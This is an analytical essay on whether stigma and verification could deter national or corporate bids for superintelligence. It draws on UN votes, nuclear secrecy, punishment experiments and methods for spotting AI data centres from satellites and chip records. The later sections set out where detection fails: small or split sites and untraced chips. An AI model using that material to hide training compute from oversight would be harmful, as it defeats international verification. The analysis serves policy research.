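On 18 March 2014 President Putin announced on television that Crimea, a part of Ukraine, was joining Russia. Western governments suspended Russia from the G8 group of large economies, froze the assets of leading officials and restricted trade. On 27 March the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity and declared the Crimean referendum on joining Russia invalid. A hundred states voted in favour and 11 against, while 58 abstained and 24 were absent. Almost half the members did not support the resolution, even though the annexation was public and widely known.

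The resolution did not mention Russia by name. *Stigmatisation in International Relations* (Rogstad, 2019) takes this as a sign that the Western drafters doubted a harsher text would pass so easily. Among African states, 24 abstained and 16 voted in favour. Brazil, China, India and South Africa all abstained and opposed a suggestion to exclude Russia from the next G20 summit. The abstaining governments did not ask for better evidence. Ecuador criticised the presence of foreign politicians at the protests in Kyiv, Botswana objected to the removal of an elected Ukrainian president, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines accused the great powers of double standards.

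Putin's defence relied on the same doubts. He said that Russia had kept within the troop limits set by its agreements with Ukraine, that its forces had not fired a shot, and that the people of Crimea had chosen freely. He cited Kosovo as a precedent and accused the United States of ruling by force in Yugoslavia, Iraq and Libya. He was disputing what the rule meant and who was entitled to enforce it, and better surveillance would not have settled that dispute.

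Rogstad (2022), in *When Stigmatization Fails*, concludes that the stigma Russia faced after annexing Crimea failed to deter its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He blames the difficulty of keeping a committed group of states together, the weak penalties those states imposed and, to some extent, Russia's efforts to turn the accusation back on the West.

But the facts were less clear in 2014 than this suggests. The soldiers who took over Crimea wore no insignia. Putin called them local self-defence units on 4 March and did not acknowledge the role of Russian troops until April. In eastern Ukraine, where fighting began that spring, Russia denied for years that it had sent regular forces. In 2022, Putin announced the attack himself and Russian columns crossed the border in plain view. On 2 March the General Assembly deplored Russia's aggression, this time by name, with 141 votes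 in favour, 5 against and 35 abstentions, but the wider condemnation did not end the war. The resolution got 41 more votes than the one in 2014, as one would expect if clear facts matter, although the invasion was also far more violent than the annexation.

### When secrecy protects a norm

Every government could see from the 2014 vote that Russia had broken a rule and that many others would not punish it. Such publicity can weaken a norm, since people keep rules partly because they believe that almost everyone else does. Taxpayers who learn that evasion is common, for example, become more willing to cheat. Similarly, Tannenwald argues that the taboo against sexual abuse of children survives many violations partly because abuse can stay hidden or contained, whereas the whole world would know about a nuclear attack.

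The logic is easiest to see with three governments, a violator, an enforcer and an onlooker. The violator decides whether to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. The enforcer, which has the best spies, learns of the programme and knows how much pressure it can apply. It can publish its evidence or hide it. If it publishes, the violator either gives up the programme and escapes punishment, or carries on and accepts the punishment. Finally, the onlooker decides whether to build its own bomb. If the enforcer has hidden its evidence, the onlooker has to guess whether the violator has a programme.

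Exposing a violation can lead an onlooking state to commit its own in two ways. The state may learn that a neighbour or enemy is arming and arm in self-defence (the threat mechanism). Or it may conclude that fewer states respect the rule than it had thought and that breaking it would bring less disgrace (the pessimism mechanism). Pessimism can spread even to countries that the violator does not endanger.

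Suppose that keeping the rule is worth 6 to the onlooker, mostly in good standing. A bomb is worth 4, plus another 5 for self-defence if the violator is building one too. If the onlooker knows of the violator's programme, it compares 9 with 6 and arms. If it knows that there is no programme, it compares 4 with 6 and keeps the rule. If it thinks there is a chance q of a secret programme, it arms only when

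4 + 5q > 6

which means when q is above 40%. So the enforcer's silence restrains the onlooker as long as its suspicion stays below that level. Pessimism would work by lowering the 6.

Suppose the enforcer gains 5 for each of the other two governments that keeps the rule and loses 1 if it hides a violation. The table shows its choices when the onlooker's suspicion is below 40%. The last column sorts thirteen secret nuclear programmes since the late 1960s by what American officials expected at the time.

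| Would the violator stop if exposed? | Would the onlooker arm if the violator carried on openly? | Value of exposing | Value of hiding | Best choice | Programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | 10 | 4 | Expose | South Korea, Taiwan, Libya, Algeria, North Korea, Iraq after 1990 |
| No | No | 5 | 4 | Expose | Argentina, Brazil |
| No | Yes | 0 | 4 | Hide | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

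The United States followed the recommendations in the table in all thirteen cases. It concealed what it knew about the five programmes in the last row and shared its information about the other eight, sometimes through private warnings to other governments or leaks to newspapers.

Israel is the clearest example of concealment. By 1969 American officials had concluded that it had a nuclear weapon, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw no way to make it give the weapon up. That summer he wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the arsenal secret. Officials feared that Egypt and Syria would seek Soviet nuclear protection (the threat mechanism) and that countries far from the Middle East would be less willing to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty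 (the pessimism mechanism). The *New York Times* reported on the arsenal in 1970, but without official confirmation other governments could still treat it as a rumour. A finding that Israel had caused the 1979 flash over the ocean would have ended a silence that Washington had kept for ten years.

South Korea received the opposite treatment. When American officials discovered its weapons programme in 1975, they also feared that its neighbours would react. But South Korea depended on American troops, loans and trade. Washington threatened to withdraw support, alerted potential suppliers and leaked the story to the press. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976.

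There are other possible explanations for this pattern. American law required sanctions against some countries that sought nuclear weapons, which made it awkward to expose an ally, and in the 1980s Washington needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. But India and Iraq were not American allies, while South Korea, whose programme Washington exposed, was one. Declassified documents also show officials giving the reasons that the model predicts, which is stronger evidence than a match between thirteen cases and a table would be alone. The officials' expectations were not always right, as North Korea went on to build and test nuclear weapons.

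Hiding violations has a drawback even for a government that wants to protect the norm. Once onlookers know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them. In the example, suspicion may rise above 40%, and the onlooker will then arm even if nobody else has. The enforcer cannot credibly promise to publish everything, because it will be tempted to stay silent again when it next finds a violation it cannot reverse. An international inspectorate has less freedom to hide what it finds, which may be one reason governments strengthened the powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1990s.

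Supporters of the clarity view can also cite much of this evidence. Kissinger wanted secrecy because he expected public proof to have consequences that rumours would not. Secrecy protected Israel as well as the norm, since other governments found it harder to punish an arsenal that nobody had confirmed. Secrecy can preserve belief in a norm this way, but nobody enforces the norm against the violator.

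The case for secrecy is weaker for superintelligence. In the last row of the table, the enforcer hides the violation because one violator is better than two. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could dominate all its rivals. If so, one violator may be as bad as two, in which case the enforcer would gain nothing by keeping quiet. But the threat mechanism would remain, because news that one country had started a bid for superintelligence could lead others to start their own. Exposure would therefore help only if someone could stop the first country.

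### Superintelligence as a stated aim

AI companies have been mostly open about their general ambitions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was turning its aim to superintelligence. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs later that year, and a company founded in 2024 is called Safe Superintelligence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most leading AI companies also plan for recursive self-improvement, to the point where AI systems do the research on their own. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that such self-improvement could turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage.

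The companies use such announcements to attract investors and staff, which suggests that outsiders' ignorance of these aims is not the main obstacle to stigma. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in a table. He rates the damage to reputation as high for developing the weapons and low for developing AI, because leadership in AI brings prestige and restraint looks like weakness. The ratings are his own judgement, not measurements, and he acknowledges that nuclear weapons bring prestige as well as stigma. The table also describes AI development as unobservable, which supports the clarity view.

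The prestige may depend on what people can see. The public sees chatbots that write software or explain a medical test and admires the companies that make them, but it does not see the laboratory experiments that might lead to a loss of control. A stated aim is also easy to dismiss as marketing, and none of these companies says that it wants power over everyone else, whatever its conduct might show. The announcements therefore show that openness about the goal is not enough for stigma, but not how people would react to proof of a dangerous act.

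Public disapproval is already considerable. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute published the same month, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. A campaign group commissioned the survey, and respondents did not have to act on their answers, but the margin is wide.

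The statement's signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Browne counts more than 800 other prominent signatories. He compares the danger to nuclear war, but notes that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. He wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition for a global ban. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. That is true if governments agree that the technology is uncontrollable, but a government that believed it could control superintelligence might see an enormous advantage in building it first. Browne's coalition therefore depends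 on persuading governments that they could not control it.

Opinions like those in the survey become stigma only when people act on them, and people may not act because they do not know how many others agree. The gas buyers faced this problem when each was privately sure of the seller's guilt. Surveys and public statements can help by making the disapproval visible, even when they contain no new information about the companies. But stigma is hard to create deliberately. In a survey experiment in Spain, short texts intended to increase the stigma on the radical right party Vox did not do so, and in some cases readers then reported finding the party more acceptable.

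Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear to create the shared disapproval that campaigning may not. They want states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival projects. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they argue that norms adapt to strategic realities. They point out that in 1930 people would have found it absurd that two countries could keep the peace by threatening to destroy each other. In their view, once security officials understand what superintelligence could do, they will treat an attempt to build it as a threat and accept sabotage as self-defence.

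The history of the nuclear taboo only partly supports this prediction. American leaders in the 1950s understood very well what nuclear weapons could do, and they responded by planning for their use. The stalemate between the superpowers did strengthen the taboo, but Tannenwald dates that effect to the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had emerged. Fear of a weapon can also lead a government to want it. If officials in Washington and Beijing come to believe that superintelligence would decide who dominates the world, some will conclude that their own country must get there first.

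Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines, meaning acts that states declare unacceptable in advance. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day. But in these cases a single state or a judge decides when someone has crossed the line. Thirty governments that want to condemn a violator together have no such decision-maker, and a vague line gives each of them an excuse to wait. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves recommend transparency and verification, partly because a poorly informed state could attack a project that was no threat.

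Shared disapproval may also take too long to form. The nuclear taboo took about fifteen years to prevail, and Tannenwald thinks the slow spread of nuclear weapons gave it time to take root. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections in which fully automated AI research would produce superintelligence within months or years. On that timescale, disapproval that began only when governments recognised the danger could come too late to affect the first attempt.

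## How people punish when the facts are in doubt

In historical cases, clear facts can rarely be separated from strong disapproval, as the two UN votes on Ukraine showed, but experimenters can change one thing at a time. Some have given people unreliable information about who broke a rule and recorded whether they punished anyway. Others have kept the accusation the same and varied the accused government's defence.

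### The public goods game

Economists often study punishment with the public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and share it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the one who gave it. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone gives everything, and with 20 if nobody gives anything. But if one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24. Someone who cares only about money therefore gives nothing, whatever the others do.

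In many versions, the players then see what the others gave and can pay to fine them. Each token a player spends on a fine takes three from the player being fined. The punisher pays the full cost, but the whole group benefits if the fined player gives more in the next round. Governments that impose sanctions face a similar problem. When players know exactly what everyone gave, they often fine the free-riders, and contributions stay high.

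*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) describes an experiment with unreliable information. In Bonn, 192 people, mostly students, played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. In some groups, every report of a player's contribution was true. In others, either one in ten or half of the reports were false and showed a random number between 0 and 20. The players knew how reliable the reports were, but not which ones were false. Some of the groups in which half the reports were false could not punish.

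| Reports | Could players punish? | Average contribution, out of 20 | How often players used a chance to punish | Tokens spent per punishment | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | Yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 2.20 | 56% |
| One in ten false | Yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 2.07 | 46% |
| Half false | Yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 1.84 | 10% |
| Half false | No | 8.8 | – | – | 44% |

In the last column, 100% means that everyone gave everything and nobody punished, and 0% means that nobody gave or punished. Players whose reports were false half the time punished about twice as often as players with true reports, though a little more mildly. Grechenig and colleagues had expected doubt to make people cautious. Part of the increase probably came from the false reports, since a random number often makes a generous player look mean. The players did allow for errors to some extent, because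 they fined large reported shortfalls less heavily than players with reliable reports did, but they fined small ones more heavily.

Many of these fines hit the wrong people. For each token spent on fining them, free-riders gave about 0.7 tokens more in the next round, while players who had already given at least the average gave almost 0.5 less. Unreliable reports did not noticeably change either reaction. When half the reports were false, groups that could punish ended up poorer than groups that could not, even though punishing was optional. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that high standards of proof are sensible where information is poor, and apply this to sanctions in international law.

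The result for small errors is less certain. When one report in ten was false, contributions barely fell. In the last five rounds, these groups achieved 44% of the possible gains, compared with 69% for groups whose reports were all true. With only twelve groups in each condition, the difference could just barely be due to chance.

### Heavier and less predictable penalties

Perhaps the fines in Bonn were too light to overcome the errors. Ambrus and Greiner, in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, varied the size of the fines as well as the accuracy of the information. In Sydney, 339 students played 50 rounds in groups of three. In each round, a player either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, which paid every member of the group 10. In about half the groups, a contributor had a 10% chance of being listed as a free-rider in the public record, but free-riders were never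 listed as contributors.

When the records were true, players earned an average of 22.8 tokens per round without punishment, 23.7 with ordinary fines that took three tokens for each one spent, and 25.5 with heavy fines that took six. When the records contained errors, they earned 22.0 without punishment, 19.1 with ordinary fines and 23.5 with heavy fines. Ordinary fines thus left them with less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had given or punished. A simple comparison of group averages cannot rule out chance as the explanation for the gap between 22.0 and 19.1, although ordinary fines did reduce earnings in a regression that pools all the conditions.

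Heavy fines raised contributions from about 4 tokens to 16 despite the errors, but they used up so much money that players earned roughly what they would have without fines. In the formula S × d × a × i, a large enough S can likewise make up for poor information. But as the Sydney groups show, a severe penalty also falls on people who kept the rule.

False records also make up a larger share of all accusations as behaviour improves. If 90 out of 100 players contribute, about nine of them will have a false record and the other ten players will be real free-riders, so nearly half of the apparent free-riders are innocent. If only 50 contribute, there will be about five false records and 50 real free-riders. A warning system for secret AI projects would have the same problem. If most developers kept the rule and the system wrongly flagged one innocent project in ten, a large share of its alarms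 would be false.

The severity of stigma is also unpredictable, since no authority sets the penalty. In *The cost of noise*, an online experiment with 320 participants from 41 countries, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2021) kept the information accurate and made the fines random instead. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target in the control groups, but between zero and six, averaging three, in the noisiest groups. Earnings fell from 10.1 tokens per round to 5.6, and participants spent about twice as much on punishing players who had contributed more than the punisher had. Better facts alone may therefore not make stigma work well if nobody can predict how harsh it will be.

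### When people can check

The players in Bonn and Sydney had no way to check a report. In *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019) gave 240 people in Hamburg reports that were wrong half the time and let them pay to raise the accuracy to 75% or 100%. Most people paid when the fee was modest, and almost all of those bought full accuracy. People who did not pay usually did not punish either, and the groups kept more of the possible gains. The Bonn players, who punished on bad information when they could not get anything better, may therefore still have cared whether it was true.

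Deciding on punishment collectively also helps. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found that groups that punished by majority vote cooperated more and earned more than groups whose members punished on their own, even when information was imperfect. This was mainly because voters punished fewer cooperators. This favours joint condemnation over each government acting on its own suspicions.

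Bystanders seem to be more careful about punishing than people who have lost money to a free-rider. In a common experiment, one person divides coins with a second, and a third, who has nothing at stake, can pay to fine the first. In one German version, the third person either knew that there were ten coins to divide or knew only that there were between two and ten, so a gift of one coin could be stingy or fair. Total fines across a range of small gifts fell from 10.8 coins to 6.1 when the sum was unknown. When the experimenters later let people pay a little to learn the sum, about a third did. Those who paid then punished more than people who had known the sum from the start, probably because the people who cared most about unfairness were the most willing to pay.

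*Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015) reports that bystanders also respond to the quality of the evidence, but not to the amount of harm or the size of the penalty. Potential violators in the same experiment responded strongly to the chance of punishment but only weakly to its size. If governments behave like this, the formula is wrong to treat the chance and size of punishment as interchangeable, and better evidence would deter more than greater disgrace. This supports the view that stigma needs a clear violation, although participants faced small fines rather than the loss of allies or trade.

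### Doubtful cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are closer to a secret AI project, because the victim often cannot prove who was responsible. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to hypothetical attacks. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a typical question, in which intelligence agencies were 70% certain that China had carried out one attack and 40% certain that Britain had carried out another. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but respondents gave allies more benefit of the doubt than they gave rivals. There may be no level of proof that would satisfy everyone. Evidence against a Chinese AI laboratory that persuaded Washington might not persuade Beijing's partners, and Washington's partners might likewise doubt evidence against an American laboratory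 that Beijing accepted.

*Responding to uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack. Support depended most on the attack's covertness, meaning how certain the attribution was and when it came.

A government can deny an attack even when no one doubts that it was responsible. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) gave cadets at the US Military Academy scenarios of deniable attacks, involving cyber operations and armed groups acting on a state's behalf. The cadets were more likely to favour an escalatory response to these attacks than to undeniable ones, but they chose less intense responses. The Bonn players reacted to unreliable reports in much the same way. Deniability may therefore weaken the reaction to an attack without preventing it.

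### Denials and applicability challenges

Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, test how well an accused government can avoid punishment by what it says in its defense. In their account, people support punishing a government when they are certain it is guilty and outraged by what it did. Certainty corresponds roughly to the three chances in the formula, and outrage to S. Those who think clear facts matter most focus on certainty, while those who hold the rival view focus on outrage.

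An accused government can defend itself in three ways. In a denial, it claims that the act did not happen or that someone else did it, as in the Soviet story about contaminated meat in Sverdlovsk. A denial can be partial, as when the Bush administration admitted that American soldiers had abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq but blamed "a few bad apples". In an applicability challenge, the government accepts the basic facts but argues that circumstances or purpose put the act outside the rule, as India did with its "peaceful nuclear explosion". In a validity challenge, it attacks the rule itself or the institution that enforces it, as Dulles did in his campaign against the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons.

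In September 2024 about 2,800 American adults read two scenarios set five years in the future. In one, news outlets reported that an unnamed country's troops might have invaded a neighbour, with hundreds of casualties. In the other, a government had reportedly jailed its opponents without charge, and dozens of people had died. The researchers randomly varied whether the country was a democracy and whether it usually obeyed international law.

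Respondents then read the government's answer. In the invasion scenario, the government either denied the attack and blamed separatists in the neighbouring country, admitted it but called it self-defence against countries that harbour terrorists (the applicability challenge), or called the traditional rules on using force obsolete (the validity challenge). A control group read that the government had declined to comment. Some respondents also read a rebuttal from a United Nations expert body. Everyone then rated four possible punishments: a public demand to stop, expulsion from the UN Human Rights Council, economic penalties, and material support for the victims. The researchers combined these ratings into one score.

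| Defence | Certainty of guilt | Outrage | Support for punishment | Effect of the UN rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Fell by 0.3 on a five-point scale | No clear change | Fell by 0.16 | Cancelled the denial |
| Applicability challenge | No clear change | Fell | Fell by 0.28 | Restored about 0.1 |
| Validity challenge | Rose | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The first three columns of results show changes relative to the government that declined to comment. The drop of 0.16 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary, and 0.28 is about a third. These are moderate effects for a single sentence from an accused government. The applicability challenge had about one and a half times as much effect as the country's record of obeying or breaking the law.

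Both successful defences reduced the wish to punish, the denial by making people less sure of the government's guilt and the applicability challenge by making them less angry about the act. Neither had the other's effect. This gives some support to both sides of the dispute. The applicability challenge worked better than the denial, at least with these wordings.

The UN's rebuttal fully offset the denial but recovered only about a third of the support lost to the applicability challenge. Even after the UN rejected it, that challenge still helped the government about as much as an unanswered denial. Reminding people that critics had accused the UN of bias made no clear difference. Morse and Pratt suggest that Americans may trust the UN more on facts than on morals, or that people in general change their minds more readily about facts.

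The difference may also come from how the UN body responded. It answered the denial with physical evidence and eyewitness testimony, but it answered the excuse only with the judgement that fear of terrorism did not justify the attack, without addressing whether the neighbour was harbouring terrorists. A report that inspectors had searched for the camps and found none might have persuaded more people. The experiment therefore shows that outside evidence can defeat a false denial, but it leaves open whether such evidence can also defeat the many excuses that depend on facts someone could check.

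Officials reacted much as the public did. In late 2024 Morse and Pratt messaged about 22,000 people on LinkedIn who worked for foreign and defence ministries, and received 285 usable responses, more than half from Americans. Applicability challenges clearly reduced the officials' support for punishment. Denials seemed to reduce it too, though the evidence was weaker. The UN's rebuttals again worked better against denials than against applicability challenges.

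The excuse swayed officials from richer countries such as the United States and Britain but had no clear effect on those from countries such as India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who responded to denials instead. With so few officials, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, better evidence would matter most in countries outside the Western alliances, whose support any broad condemnation needs. The vote on Crimea suggests otherwise, because the governments that abstained did not give missing evidence as their reason. It is hard to say whether the officials' answers or the vote is the better guide, since officials answering privately on LinkedIn do not have to weigh their country's ties with the accused.

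### From invasions to training runs

A developer accused of making a bid for superintelligence could use the same defenses. It could deny that it had trained such a model, or admit the training run and say that the purpose was to sell software, cure diseases or keep up with a dangerous rival. Inspectors with access to its data centers might disprove the denial. The excuse would be harder to rebut unless they could also find out what the developer was trying to do. An excuse is also safer for the accused, because admitting the facts leaves fewer lies for others to expose later.

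The comparison is limited because Morse and Pratt deliberately chose laws that almost everyone accepts, and they expect violations of newer norms to bring less backlash. A rule against a bid for superintelligence would be new, so breaking it might draw much less disapproval to begin with. A validity challenge, which achieved little against the ban on aggression, might also work better against a new rule that many governments already consider unfair or mistaken. Both scenarios also involved deaths, whereas a training run need not hurt anyone.

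The accused in these scenarios were governments, while the developer of a frontier AI model is usually a company. People may judge a company more harshly than a state, or may blame a government less when a company acts for it, which is a question for experiments on delegated blame. The respondents also didn't have to infer the accused's purpose from its conduct, as participants do in experiments on judging intent, and they risked nothing by supporting sanctions, unlike real governments.

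The games were played for real money over repeated rounds, and punishment worked mainly by changing what people did in the next round. This took time. Even with true reports, the Bonn groups that could punish achieved only 42% of the possible gains in the first five rounds, compared with 69% in the last five. A developer that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence might never face a second round. Stigma would then have to deter the first attempt, so the developer would need to expect, before starting the run, that outsiders would find out about it.

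## Can outsiders see a frontier training run?

A developer that wanted to keep a training run secret would have to hide the building, the chips inside it, the computation they perform, and the abilities of the finished model. The building is the hardest to hide, since anyone can buy a satellite image of it. Sales figures show roughly who bought the chips. The computation leaves almost no trace outside the site, and a company can use a finished model for months without telling anyone. Outsiders may therefore be able to see the site without being able to tell whether the project is a violation.

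### The building

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the nonprofit research institute uses cooling equipment to find and measure data centers. Its analysts look for three features that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. They also read permits, company announcements and local news. After learning that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because an Amazon site in Indiana had the same design.

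The analysts then estimate a site's power from the number and size of its fans. One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives the towers a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building supports this estimate. It states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which comes to 212 MW at the industry's usual conversion of about 4.4 kilowatts of heat for every three gallons a minute.

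Power gives only a rough idea of computing capacity, because some chips do much more with the same electricity. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. Epoch AI's latest figures for it are 1,246 MW and about 1.48 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. On these estimates, the Chinese site needs about two and a half times as much power for the same computing capacity. An analyst who worked from its power and assumed it used the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its capacity by that factor.

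According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of the institute's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger errors happen when analysts mistake one kind of equipment for another. They once took the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

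Epoch's coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025 its map included about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 it included 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December the share was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, so the gaps in its map are not evidence of concealment. Intelligence agencies, which have their own satellites and informants, can presumably find more than Epoch, a small institute that relies mostly on public sources.

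Images also let outsiders check what companies say. In April 2025, the developer of a large data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that the foundations were unfinished less than three weeks earlier. The same report describes a breach at the first Colossus site, where xAI (now SpaceXAI) had permission for 15 gas turbines but aerial photographs showed 35. After local people complained, the company began to remove the extra turbines.

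The turbine case is a small example of public disapproval working as the clarity view predicts. Anyone could count the turbines, and the owner was publicly known. It was also an easy case because the rule concerned objects standing outdoors, while a rule on training would concern what happens inside the building.

### The smallest detectable site

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that capacity, the chips and their supporting equipment fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they produce enough heat to need cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them next to a small building looks unusual. A site with a tenth of the capacity can use the kind of chillers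 found on hospitals and supermarkets. With a hundredth, everything fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The 10 MW figure rests on a single open analysis, in which a computer program classified satellite images. The program recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this shows detection is possible at 10 MW but does not rule it out at smaller sites. However, the figure may be too optimistic, because recognising a data center in a picture of the right place is easier than finding it somewhere in a large country. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to such a search. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

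Electricity records are of limited help in identifying AI training runs. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, unlike offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 MW. A power company could list its steady customers of that size without knowing which of them train AI models.

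Whether a 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on the size of the training run that a rule prohibits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four set a strict limit on a training run's total computation, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach three such limits if each H100-equivalent achieved 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

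| Site, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from above | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 4 weeks | 10 months | 80 years |
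| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

To exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator would need a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents for most of a year, and other countries would have a good chance of noticing the building. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator could exceed it within a year using chips that fit in a single container. Negotiators who want violations to be visible would therefore prefer a high limit. But better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so a limit meant to prevent a particular danger has to fall over time. As it falls, violators can use smaller sites, which satellites are more likely to miss. Developers can also spread training over several smaller sites, which weakens any check based on the size of one building.

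All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government actively trying to do so could conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that there is little research on concealment. A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so it would need 15 months for a run that Colossus 2 could finish in one. That delay would be a serious handicap in an open race, but it would matter less if everyone else had stopped.

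### Who has the chips

Investigators can trace chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. This is feasible because so few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all advanced processors, and that only three firms produce the fast memory these processors need.

Using data from Epoch AI, which counts chips in H100-equivalents, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in Chinese hands and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Most chips are easy to trace because ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

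The number of untraced chips roughly limits how large a hidden site could be. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100-equivalents is still two-thirds of Colossus 2, so this limit alone doesn't rule out a very large hidden site. But that many chips in one place would need roughly a gigawatt of power, and satellites would easily find them. Chip tracing and satellite imagery together make it hard to hide a single giant data center, but smaller ones could still be hidden.

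Nobody has followed the chips from the factory to the rack, so their ownership has to be estimated. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership describes how the institute combines Nvidia's public statements with analysts' estimates and capital spending figures. Nvidia has said, for example, that its four or five largest customers account for about half its data center revenue, and analysts then estimate how much each of them bought. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, which makes the estimates least reliable for the country American officials most want to watch.

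Knowing who owns a data center also does not reveal who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the first Colossus data center and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, products such as search and advertising, and outside customers, in proportions it does not publish. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much capacity each leading developer has. Since developers rarely disclose this, Epoch AI infers it from spending and power, and considers its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta especially uncertain.

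### Training or serving customers

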